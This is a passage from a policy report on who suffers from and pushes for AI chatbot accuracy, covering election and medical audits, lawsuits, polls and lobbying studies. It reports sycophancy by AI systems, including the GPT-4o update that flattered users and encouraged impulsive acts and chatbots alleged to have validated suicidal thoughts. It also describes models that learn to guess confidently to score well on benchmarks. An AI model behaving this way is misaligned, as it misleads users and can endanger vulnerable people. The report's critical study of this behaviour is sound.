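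*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes a larger audit that ran closer to the midterm elections. Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the firm Dewey Digital to ask seven AI products questions taken word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. By late October the firm had collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races. In an October sample, 13.9 percent of answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9 percent could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. These results are interim, and the announcement does not give the sample size.

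Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. About a third of Claude's answers to voting questions were outdated or inaccurate, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. Spanish speakers again fared worse, this time because they got fewer answers. On the same voting questions, 32 percent of attempts in Spanish produced a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14 percent in English.

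In *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), OpenAI promised to start showing US users voting information from Democracy Works, a nonprofit that supplies election data, in the fall, between the June and October audits. The October audit still found errors in ChatGPT's answers, but it asked different questions from the June one, so comparing the two doesn't show how much the partnership helped. De la Fuente and colleagues point out that developers usually make such arrangements before major national elections, which leaves primaries, local elections and off years less well covered.

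Estimates vary widely even for plain factual errors. Gardner reports at least one clear error in 5.1 percent of answers across all questions in the October sample. Forum AI, which put more than 3,100 questions about the news to four chatbots, found at least one factual error in nearly 36 percent of answers about elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The two studies used different questions, products and scoring, so a legislator who wants to know how often chatbots are wrong about elections has no single figure, and a developer can cite the lowest one.

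### Medicine

Medical researchers have also estimated what could happen to someone who followed AI advice. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), since updated with newer models, uses 100 cases in ten specialties, based on written requests for advice from primary care physicians to specialists at Stanford. It also includes 1,000 variants with changes to details that should not affect the recommendation. Three physicians rated how much good or harm each of 4,249 possible actions would do, such as ordering a test or prescribing a drug. An AI grader then checked which of these actions each system had recommended. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians had rated it that way.

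The share of cases with a potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9 to 24.6 percent across 20 general and medical language models and four specialized clinical tools. More than 80 percent of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a critical test. Omissions are hard for patients to spot because an incomplete answer can look complete. The clinical tools, which search medical literature and guidelines before answering, made the fewest errors.

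Wu and colleagues also scored a hypothetical physician who did nothing. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37 percent of cases, more than any AI system did. In a randomized study of 101 US physicians, those with access to AI wrote better plans than those without it. But the physicians with AI still left out many good recommendations it had given them, and scored below several AI systems working alone.

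The results apply most directly to physicians who ask AI about their patients. A patient typing a question at home will leave out details that a doctor would include, which could make the answers worse. The severe-error rates may be too high, though, because the grader often counted an action as omitted when the AI had implied it without spelling it out.

### From wrong answers to injured people

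An audit measures the share of answers that are wrong. The number of people harmed also depends on how many ask, how many act on the answer without checking it, and how many of those would otherwise have avoided harm. Suppose a million people each ask one question about how to vote, and 5.9 percent of them, or 59,000, get a misleading answer, as in the October sample. If half of them rely on the answer and one in ten of those loses a vote as a result, 2,950 people lose their votes. If one in ten relies on it and one in a hundred of those loses a vote, the number is 59. Only the 5.9 percent comes from an audit, and changing the other figures, which are guesses, changes the result fiftyfold in this example.

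None of these audits followed real users, and official records would not show who was harmed by a wrong answer. A county can count late registrations, but it has no reason to ask each applicant where they got the wrong date.

In *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute studied users directly. They estimated that about one in eight British voters turned to chatbots for information around the 2024 general election, and they found little evidence that conversational AI leaves people less informed. That is good news, but it does not contradict the audits. People can learn a good deal about the parties from a chatbot and still get the wrong deadline from it, an error that a test of general political knowledge would not detect.

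The British study and the medical one compare AI with something else people might use or do, while the voting audits compare it with a perfect answer. A voter's real alternative may be an old web page, a mistaken neighbor or no answer at all. Researchers could test whether chatbots leave voters worse off by putting the same questions through an ordinary search engine and scoring what a voter finds in five minutes. Without that comparison, the audits show that there are many errors to fix, but not how much harm those errors add.

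### Ordinary users in court

Courts and tribunals record harm only when someone notices it and has a reason to file. Jake Moffatt filed a claim against Air Canada over an answer from the chatbot on its website. After a death in the family in 2022, Moffatt had asked about bereavement fares, and the chatbot answered that travelers could apply for the discount after buying a ticket, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims online, rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812.

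Moffatt had several advantages that the voter with the wrong registration deadline lacks. Moffatt learned of the error when the refund was refused, had a screenshot to prove it, could put a dollar figure on the loss, and had bought something from the company that owned the chatbot. The tribunal was also cheap to use. Its decision does not bind other judges, but it showed businesses that they may have to honor what their chatbots promise, which helped other customers in a small way.

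The voter's loss is hard to value in money, and many users pay nothing for the chatbot. OpenAI's US consumer terms cap its liability at $100 or what the user paid in the previous year, whichever is greater. The terms send most disputes to individual arbitration, unless the user opts out within 30 days of signing up, and bar class actions. Class actions matter a great deal for a diffuse interest because one law firm can sue on behalf of everyone who lost a little and take its fee from the total, so nobody has to persuade millions of people to contribute. Where the terms hold, users can't use the legal system's main answer to Olson's problem.

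### People and businesses named in false statements

A false statement about a named person gives that person a much larger stake in accuracy. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit, and it invented an accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, had embezzled money from a gun rights group. Walters had nothing to do with the case. The journalist soon found that the claim was false and never published it, but Walters sued OpenAI for defamation.

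OpenAI won in May 2025 without a trial. The Georgia judge held that a reader in the journalist's position could not reasonably have taken the output as fact, given OpenAI's warnings about errors and what the journalist already knew. Walters also had not shown that OpenAI was negligent or that the statement had done any damage. The ruling gives developers some credit for working to reduce errors, which should help users in general. It also rewards them for warning people that answers may be wrong, which is much cheaper than improving the answers.

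Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, has a stronger claim in one respect, because it alleges that it lost customers. Google's AI summaries showed people searching for the company a false claim that the state's attorney general was suing it. Wolf River sued in March 2025 and is seeking more than $100 million. The early disputes were over whether a state or federal court should hear the case, and no court had ruled on the merits by the end of 2025. A win would show developers that false statements about a business can be expensive, which would give them reason to take more care with statements about any business but no new reason to check information about polling places.

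Some claimants who sue over false AI statements get a remedy only for themselves. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025 over false statements its AI had made about the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021. They settled that August, and Starbuck became an adviser to Meta on political bias in its AI. In September 2025 a court in Hamburg ordered Elon Musk's company xAI to stop its chatbot Grok from repeating a false claim about the funding of Campact, a German campaign group, but the order did not cover the rest of Grok's output.

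Fixing an error for one person can make answers worse for others. In 2023 Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT had described him as a convicted criminal in a bribery scandal he had helped to expose. In late 2024 users discovered that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer whenever it was about to write certain names, including Hood's. The filter blocked true answers about him as well as the false one.

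People in Europe can also act under the General Data Protection Regulation, which requires companies to keep personal data accurate and lets nonprofits file complaints on someone's behalf. The Austrian privacy group noyb filed one in April 2024, after ChatGPT repeatedly gave a wrong birth date for a public figure and OpenAI said it could not correct the date. Austria's regulator passed the complaint to Ireland's, since OpenAI has its European base there. In March 2025, noyb filed a second complaint in Norway over ChatGPT's false claim that Arve Hjalmar Holmen had murdered two of his children. Neither complaint had led to a published decision by the end of 2025.

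A win for noyb could help many more people than a win for Wolf River, because a regulator can order a company to change how it handles everyone's data. But the rule protects only information about identifiable people, so noyb could not complain about an outdated ballot deadline under the same article.

### Publishers

Publishers can easily see when an assistant misrepresents their work, and they already pay lawyers. The EBU and BBC audit cites a survey in which 42 percent of UK adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its reporting contained errors. Press Gazette also reports that 35 percent agree that the news source should be responsible for errors in AI-generated news, even though it did not write the summary.

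The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and Dow Jones and the New York Post sued the AI search company Perplexity in October 2024. Both suits are mainly about copyright, but the publishers also allege that the companies' products credited them with material they never published. In 2025, judges allowed the central claims in both cases to proceed, but neither case had reached trial by the end of the year.

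If the newspapers won on false attribution, readers would gain too, because AI companies would have to check that a cited article contains what the answer attributes to it. That could address some of the sourcing faults that made up much of the broadcasters' audit. A publisher's right to payment under copyright does not depend on whether the answer was correct, so the effect of a copyright win on users would depend on how developers responded. Suzgun and colleagues found that over 70 percent of errors came from retrieving the wrong source or missing the relevant one, and that turning off web search cut accuracy by 31 to 46 percent. Answers would probably improve if developers licensed more journalism, and get worse if they dropped the newspapers from their search results.

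### Bereaved families and attorneys general

The most serious individual losses are deaths. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which runs chatbots that play characters, in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son's suicide. A federal judge let most of the case go ahead in 2025, and in January 2026 Character.AI and its co-defendant, Google, agreed to settle it along with similar suits. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, alleging that ChatGPT had validated his suicidal thoughts. OpenAI denies responsibility, and the case had not gone to trial by the end of 2025. In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced the delusions of her son, who killed her and then himself.

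Unlike the misinformed voter, these families know that something terrible happened, and they can sue using saved conversations that show what the chatbot wrote. Their complaints are mostly about sycophancy, alleging that the chatbot agreed with a person it should have contradicted. Damages would go to the families, but the suits were also followed by changes that affect other users. Character.AI stopped letting minors hold open-ended conversations with its characters in late 2025, and OpenAI introduced parental controls a month after the Raines sued. These changes address dangers to children but don't make routine factual answers more accurate.

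State attorneys general can sue without having been harmed themselves. Eight of them sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida sued in June (Tech Policy Press, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI points to its protections for young users and says it wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry. The suits are at an early stage.

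Under consumer protection laws, attorneys general can usually seek penalties and court orders without proving which individuals relied on a false claim. This suits harms spread across many people, and an order about medical advice could improve answers for every patient who uses ChatGPT. But misleading advertising is the easiest violation to prove. In 2024, for example, Texas's attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, which sells AI software to hospitals and had advertised a rate of severe errors below one in 100,000. Pieces denied wrongdoing and agreed to disclose how it arrived at such figures. The settlement gave hospitals better information about the product's accuracy but did not require the product to be more accurate. Attorneys general have a much weaker case against a company that makes no promises about accuracy.

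Attorneys general also choose their cases with voters in mind, as the theory of policy entrepreneurs would predict. They have put teenagers' deaths and dangerous medical advice ahead of outdated ballot rules, although New York's attorney general had warned publicly about chatbots' errors on elections. Those priorities may well be right, but they leave the most common errors to anyone else who has time to pursue them.

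### Nonprofits

On November 12, 2026, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models, citing California's laws against unfair business practices and the companies' own warnings about the dangers (Claims Journal, 2026, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*). The case is new, and a win would do little directly for accuracy, since the suit concerns threats to humanity, not existing chatbots' mistakes.

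California's unfair competition law lets a private party that has lost money or property seek a court order to protect the public. In 2023 the state's supreme court held that an organization can meet this condition by spending its own resources to counter a practice it objects to. A voting rights group that had paid staff to correct chatbots' errors might therefore be able to seek an order covering every user. It would have to show that the errors were an unfair or deceptive business practice, which no court has established for a wrong answer about an election. It would also have to pay its lawyers while every user shared the benefit, so it would need a donor to fund the suit.

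The table lists the main interests in AI accuracy. Its entries on who can sue refer to the United States unless they name another place.

| Interest | Size of the individual stake | Is the harm visible? | Who can sue | Who speaks for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users with everyday questions | Usually a few dollars or some wasted time | Rarely | The user, in principle, though small losses and contract terms deter nearly everyone | Auditors, occasionally |
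| Voters | A small chance of losing a vote | The lost vote often is, but the chatbot's part in it seldom is | No clear claimant, since the loss has no price | Election officials, voting rights groups and auditors |
| Patients | From nothing to death | Seldom, because most severe errors are omissions | The patient or family, if they can prove the cause; attorneys general | Medical researchers and attorneys general |
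| People and businesses named in false statements | Reputation and income, with Wolf River claiming over $100 million | Often, once a customer or journalist mentions it | The person or business; in Europe, also nonprofits through privacy regulators | Their own lawyers, and noyb in Europe |
| Publishers | Large, in revenue and readers' trust | Yes, since they know what they published | The publisher, mainly over copyright | Their own lawyers and trade bodies such as the EBU |
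| Bereaved families | The death of a relative | Yes, often with saved conversations as evidence | The family or estate; attorneys general | Plaintiffs' lawyers and attorneys general |
| AI developers | Large, in the cost of better answers and of lawsuits | Yes, in their accounts | The developer, which can challenge a rule in court | Their own lawyers and lobbyists |

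## Experiments and surveys: whether people notice and reward accuracy

Few people sue over a chatbot's wrong answer, but anyone can switch to another chatbot. Competition could therefore partly make up for weak political representation if people notice which systems are more accurate and prefer them. Much of the evidence on whether they do comes from experiments on sycophancy, where the answer that pleases a user can differ from the true one.

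### How people rate an AI that agrees with them

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used four personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged each writer to be in the wrong. The researchers asked 804 people to imagine being the writer and showed them an AI reply that either supported the writer or agreed with the forum. In a second experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI over eight rounds of chat. The researchers instructed the AI to treat the user's behavior as justified for some participants and unjustified for the others.

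In both experiments, people rated the sycophantic AI's answers about 9 percent higher in quality, trusted it 6 to 9 percent more and were 13 percent more inclined to use it again. After the live chats, those who had talked to the sycophantic AI were about one point surer on a seven-point scale that they had been right, and about half a point less willing to apologize or make amends.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the version of the work published in *Science*, added a third experiment with 801 participants. The researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Those who thought it came from an AI trusted it less, but it influenced their view of the conflict just as much. General distrust of AI may therefore do little to protect people from its errors. Cheng and colleagues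 conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem, because sycophancy attracts users.

These experiments had no neutral AI, so the alternative to a supportive AI was a disapproving one. People unsurprisingly prefer hearing that they were right about a quarrel. The results don't show that they would also prefer a chatbot that agreed with them when they had a registration deadline wrong, a mistake that could make them miss out on something they care about.

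*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes an experiment in which 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic AI, a neutral one and a challenging one, and then chose which they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic AI was chosen by 54.6 percent, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. The other 45 percent chose the neutral or challenging AI, which is enough customers to support a less flattering product.

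Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, measured accuracy as well as approval. They tested GPT-5.4-mini unmodified and with instructions that made it "objective", mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. All four versions scored 53 to 54 percent on a general knowledge test. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer to a factual question, the objective version ended up with the right answer 82 percent of the time, the unmodified one 60 percent, the mildly sycophantic one 45 percent and the strongly sycophantic one 9 percent.

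Then 200 people discussed policy questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, with one of the four assistants. On five-point scales, they rated the objective assistant 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the unmodified one. They also rated the objective assistant the least respectful of the four. It may have been useful, since people lost confidence in their opinion in 14 percent of discussions with it and in 4 percent of those with the unmodified version. In a second study, 198 people revised emails with an assistant's feedback, and their final drafts were about equally good whichever version they used, so the quality of the drafts gave them no reason to choose the objective one.

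The policy questions had no correct answers, so nobody in these studies chose an inaccurate assistant over an accurate one. The instructions also changed the assistant's tone, so Naveed and Fain can't tell whether people disliked the disagreement or the way it was expressed. If tone was the problem, developers could fix it without giving up accuracy. But people rated the strongly sycophantic assistant about as highly as the unmodified one, although the sycophantic one was far worse at sticking to a correct answer. A developer whose assistant became that much worse might see no change in its ratings.

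### Whether people catch errors

Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, asked 24 beginners to find faults in machine-learning models with the help of two chatbots, one much more sycophantic than the other. With the more sycophantic one, they were less likely to correct their own misconceptions and spent more time on unhelpful suggestions. Most did not notice that it was too agreeable. The study was small, but its tasks had right and wrong answers.

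A larger experiment used a puzzle in which people try to work out the rule behind sets of three numbers. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) starts with a mathematical model of a perfectly logical person who asks for evidence and gets only examples that fit their current guess. That person becomes more and more certain without getting closer to the truth. Among 557 participants, those who got unbiased examples found the rule about five times as often as those who used an ordinary chatbot. The ordinary chatbot left people about as overconfident as one instructed to be sycophantic. These participants could not have found their mistake by reasoning better, because they never saw the evidence that would have revealed it.

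People also judge accuracy by the wrong signs. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found that people who read a model's usual explanations overestimated how often its answers were right. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. A developer could therefore gain trust more easily by lengthening explanations than by improving accuracy.

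People could make up for this by checking, but few seem to. Searching for information is among the most common uses of chatbots, according to Pew Research Center (2026). When Pew tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025, people who saw an AI summary on a Google results page clicked on one of its sources in 1 percent of visits. Most of those searches were probably about matters too small to be worth the time to check, so the low rate fits Downs's account of rational ignorance. But a voter who sees a registration deadline in a summary may not realize that the date is worth checking.

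People are better at catching AI errors when they are shown which parts of an answer are doubtful. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, had people choose between cars using either ordinary web search or an AI search tool. People with the AI tool were faster and about as accurate on routine tasks, but they often relied on the tool when it was wrong. When the researchers used color to mark claims in which the AI had less confidence, people caught many more of the errors. Steyvers and colleagues likewise found that people were better at judging answers when the wording reflected the model's confidence. But developers decide whether to show users this information, and marking doubtful answers may make their product look worse than a rival's.

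### An update that users liked

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it was too sycophantic. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company explained the failure in unusual detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI refines its models by scoring their answers and adjusting the models to produce more high-scoring answers. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new version's answers flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

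Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and sided with the users. It later called this the wrong decision. In the same account, OpenAI said it had mostly used its tests for hallucinations (confident false statements) to track progress, not to block a release. It promised to start treating hallucination and sycophancy as reasons to hold a model back.

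The episode shows that user approval can make a product less candid even when the company has good reason to avoid that. But it was also a success of a kind for users, many of whom noticed the flattery, mocked it in public and got it removed within a week. They could do this because the flattery was blatant and everyone was getting it at once. An outdated rule about mail ballots is less likely to get the same response, because it reaches fewer people and the error isn't obvious from a screenshot.

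Customers later used the same influence in the opposite direction, to bring back a less accurate model. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it described as more accurate and less sycophantic. Many users protested that they missed the old model's warmth, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. The protesters included some of the most committed customers in the market. They weren't asking for more errors, and some had built their routines around the older model.

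### Tests that reward guessing

Buyers who can't judge accuracy themselves can look at benchmarks, the standard sets of questions developers use to compare models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that these tests encourage errors. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know." A model with a 30 percent chance of being right would average 0.3 points by guessing and none by admitting uncertainty. Since developers train models to do well on such tests, the models learn to guess.

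Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it should be before answering and setting the penalty to match. If the threshold is t, a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, and a model with probability p of being right expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

from guessing. This is positive only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75 percent, each error costs three points, so the model with a 30 percent chance would expect to lose 1.8 points by guessing and would do better to decline.

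OpenAI, where several of the paper's authors worked, illustrated the problem with two of its own models on a test of short factual questions. One answered 24 percent correctly and 75 percent incorrectly, and almost never declined. The other answered 22 percent correctly and 26 percent incorrectly, and declined the rest. By the usual measure, the share of correct answers, the first is slightly better. If each correct answer earned one point and each error lost one, the first would score −51 and the second −4.

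A developer that trained its model to admit doubt would fall in the rankings unless the tests changed, and everyone who reads the rankings would benefit if they did. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the maintainers of the leading benchmarks to change their scoring, since adding a few more tests for hallucination would leave the incentive in place. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, released a test that deducts points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer. But better scoring won't help much if users dislike chatbots that often say they don't know. The experiments on sycophancy suggest that they might, but those experiments tested reactions to disagreement, and people may be more forgiving of doubt.

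### Where buyers do reward accuracy

Developers advertise accuracy, which they probably wouldn't do if nobody cared about it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, for example, it said that the model's answers with web search were about 45 percent less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a factual error.

Demand is strongest among businesses. A hospital or law firm makes one purchase on behalf of many patients or clients and is responsible for mistakes. Similarly, a bank whose chatbot serves a million customers has a large stake in accuracy, even if each customer's stake is small. Such buyers can test a system before signing a contract and employ people who can recognize a wrong answer. Olson saw much the same advantage in small groups, and it gives developers a commercial reason to reduce errors.

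Even expert buyers can struggle to find out how accurate an AI product is. LexisNexis advertised that its AI legal research tool provided linked citations free of hallucinations. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested that tool and others from Thomson Reuters, and found that they hallucinated on between 17 and 33 percent of questions. The tools did better than GPT-4, but worse than the advertising had led lawyers to expect. Texas's case against Pieces Technologies, which sold software to hospitals, was also about an advertised error rate.

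Error rates have also fallen. The BBC and States United both found fewer problems when they repeated their audits of free products. If the trend continues, the market may solve much of the problem without political action.

How much free users benefit from these gains depends on where the gains come from. Better training improves every answer a model gives, so free users benefit from work that developers do for banks and hospitals. Other gains come from spending more on each answer, by searching more sources or letting the model reason for longer, and developers have less reason to do that for people who bring in little money. When GPT-5 came out, free users could use it up to a limit, after which ChatGPT switched them to a smaller model. In the 2026 audit of voting answers, the most expensive model gave complete answers far more often than the cheapest. The Financial Times reported in 2025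 that about 5 percent of ChatGPT's users paid for it.

Business customers also care most about the questions their businesses depend on. A bank doesn't lose money if a chatbot misstates Utah's rules on mail ballots, so AI developers responding to commercial pressure may leave such errors in place long after fixing the ones that matter to companies.

### What opinion polls measure

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys of Americans' views on AI for Our World in Data, because question wording can change the answers considerably. All five found more negative views than positive ones, though the size of the negative majority depended on whether the survey offered a middle option. In Pew's survey, which did, 52 percent were more concerned than excited, 9 percent were more excited than concerned, and 37 percent chose the middle option.

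*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in late September, in which 64 percent held this view, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the same month, found that 73 percent were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 86 percent wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* found that 65 percent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

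These figures show that people want AI slower, safer and under human control, but they don't measure concern about wrong answers. An official could respond to all of that without making a chatbot's voting advice more accurate. The 86 percent who want independent standards might well be glad for them to cover accuracy too, but the question was about safety.

Surveys about AI suggest that people value accuracy and doubt they are getting it. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey by Coelho and Hale in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value when asked what they expected of AI. In a 2025 Pew survey, about half of those who got news from chatbots said they at least sometimes saw news there that they thought was inaccurate. This is some evidence that users notice errors, though the survey didn't establish whether they were right. Many evidently keep using chatbots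 anyway. Quinnipiac University's March 2026 poll found that Americans' use of AI was rising while their trust in it stayed low. Distrust would put market pressure on developers only if it made people stop using AI or switch to a better product.

People can also care about an issue without voting on it. Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) reports in its headline that 71 percent of voters prefer candidates who support stricter AI guardrails, but someone with that preference can still vote entirely on the cost of living. When the same poll's respondents were asked which party would do better on seven issues, 16 percent had no opinion on AI, compared with 4 to 6 percent on each of the others. Voters who want to vote on AI may not know whom to choose, since 39 percent in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party to handle it well. If accuracy became a voting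 issue, politicians could gain by acting on it even if nobody organized. Evidence that this had happened would therefore count against the prediction that diffuse interests go unheard.

Relatively few people currently depend on chatbots for voting information, this report's main example. In the AP-NORC poll, 12 percent had used or planned to use AI to find out how to vote, and 10 percent to find out how to register. Each figure still represents more than 25 million adults, but a politician might reasonably think that most voters have no direct experience of the problem.

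Olson's argument depends on whether people will give money or time, but the polls on concern can only establish that there is an interest to represent. None of their headline findings is about donating, paying more for a more accurate product or joining a group.

Surveys asking people what they would pay for accuracy would help only a little, because people tend to promise more than they give when the money is real. Subscriptions are a poor measure too, since a paid plan bundles accuracy with higher usage limits and extra features. A better test would give participants $20 and let them keep it, spend part of it on an assistant with a lower published error rate, or donate part of it to an auditor whose results everyone could read. If many people bought the better assistant and few donated, users would value accuracy for themselves but leave others to fund the public benefit, as Olson predicts.

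## Lobbying, public comments and interviews: who is heard on AI policy

AI developers have little commercial reason to fix an error about Utah's ballot rules, so voters who need the right answer may depend on officials to demand one. Officials' demands depend partly on whom they hear from. Comments to agencies, lobbying reports and campaign finance filings are good evidence of which companies and advocacy groups try to influence AI policy, but much weaker evidence of whether they succeed.

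### Comments to federal agencies

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 13,698 comments from 40 AI dockets at ten federal agencies for *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*. A docket is the public file for a proposed rule or a request for information. Each of the 40 had led to a government response, such as a report or guidance.

To study what evidence each kind of commenter gives officials, Tran and colleagues excluded 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, along with near-identical letters from organized campaigns. Earlier studies had found that such comments seldom contain much substance or change rules. Individuals wrote 8,327 of the short comments, about three-fifths of all the comments the agencies received. Many members of the public take part in AI policy, but mostly in a form that agencies can easily discount.

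Businesses wrote 709 of the remaining 2,664 comments, more than any other type of commenter. A language model extracted about 26,500 citations from the comments, more than half of them to websites and the rest to research articles, government documents and legal sources. Because longer comments contain more citations, Tran and colleagues compared commenters at equal length. Civil society organizations cited 2.3 times as many sources as businesses, and universities 2.4 times as many. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses. Trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, cited laws and court cases more than three times as often as the businesses.

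This differs from what a common theory of capture predicts, which is that well-funded companies overwhelm regulators with technical material that nobody else can match. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that companies do this through comments alone. Businesses also did not rely unusually heavily on their own work. Of the 779 commenters, 38 accounted for 55 percent of all citations to a commenter's own material. These were 13 civil society organizations, 10 businesses, nine universities and six trade associations.

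Counting citations, however, is a crude way to measure a comment's strength. A developer can report its own test results without citing anything, and former Environmental Protection Agency officials said in a survey that they valued data and technical recommendations. Because civil society groups cite many kinds of source, Tran and colleagues call them "honest brokers," meaning that they widen the range of options presented to officials. But the study did not record what the commenters recommended, and a group could cite 50 varied sources that all support the one policy it wants.

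### Whether comments change rules

Many of the 40 dockets have not produced a rule, so Tran and colleagues could not test whether the evidence made any difference. Research on other subjects gives some idea. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee compared what almost 1,700 comments asked for with the changes agencies made between the proposed and final versions of more than 30 rules. The agencies tended to change rules in the direction business commenters wanted, but did not appear to do the same for other commenters. This tendency was stronger when businesses made up a larger share of the commenters.

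That is some of the most direct evidence that agencies favor business, but it has another possible explanation. An agency that expects industry to complain could propose a stricter rule than it wants and then soften it, and this would look like influence in the study. Other studies have mixed findings. Two early studies found little evidence that businesses had disproportionate influence, according to Tran and colleagues, and studies using software to compare large numbers of comments with final rules have found weak links at best.

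A detailed reply from an agency is weak evidence that a comment changed the rule. Alexander Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026) analyzed 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. About two-thirds of the agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love attributes this to agencies wanting a record that will stand up in court while keeping their freedom to decide. If so, agencies have less reason to answer a group that can't afford to sue, however good its evidence.

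### What insiders and reporters see

Companies can also reach officials in ways that leave no public record. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues report on 17 interviews from early 2024 with AI policy experts, including congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. Most were in the United States, and none worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI models.

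Experts in 15 of the interviews named agenda-setting as an important channel of industry influence. This means shaping which problems officials discuss and which solutions they consider. For example, companies argue that regulation would make the United States lose its lead over China, or offer their own voluntary commitments as the model for future rules. Experts mentioned advocacy, which includes private meetings and dinners, in 13 interviews, and the influence of industry money on academic research in 10. They mentioned information management, such as withholding facts about how a company built its models, in nine.

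A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies like to argue about technical details because they know far more about them than their opponents do. A rule on AI accuracy would invite such arguments, because someone would have to decide which questions to test, how to score a partly correct answer and what error rate to allow, and the developers would have most of the data.

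The interviewers showed the experts a list of possible channels and asked which were relevant, which may have prompted some of the answers. They also chose the experts partly through their own contacts. Wei and colleagues call something regulatory capture only if industry influence leads to a policy that harms the public interest, and most of the experts did not think this had happened with US policy on general-purpose AI. The experts worried mainly that the policy might be too weak or never be adopted.

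*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) found signs of regulatory capture in 89 of 100 news articles, partly because it defined capture broadly. Seven researchers discussed news reports weekly for ten months, and used these and earlier studies to develop a list of 27 mechanisms of capture. The list includes lobbying and political donations, but also exaggerating what a technology can do and taking a self-serving view of copyright law. The researchers then applied it to 25 articles from their own collection and 75 Reuters stories published around three international AI summits and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act. They found 249 instances of these mechanisms in all.

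Two people labeled each article independently. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35, then settled their differences by discussion. The results also depended on the choice of articles, with lobbying appearing in 40 percent of the team's own collection but only 3 percent of the Reuters stories. The low figure is probably because reporters can cover a company's public claim that regulation will stifle innovation the same day, but may never learn of a private meeting with a senator's staff. Birhane and colleagues say they cannot tell from their results whether any of these tactics affected regulation.

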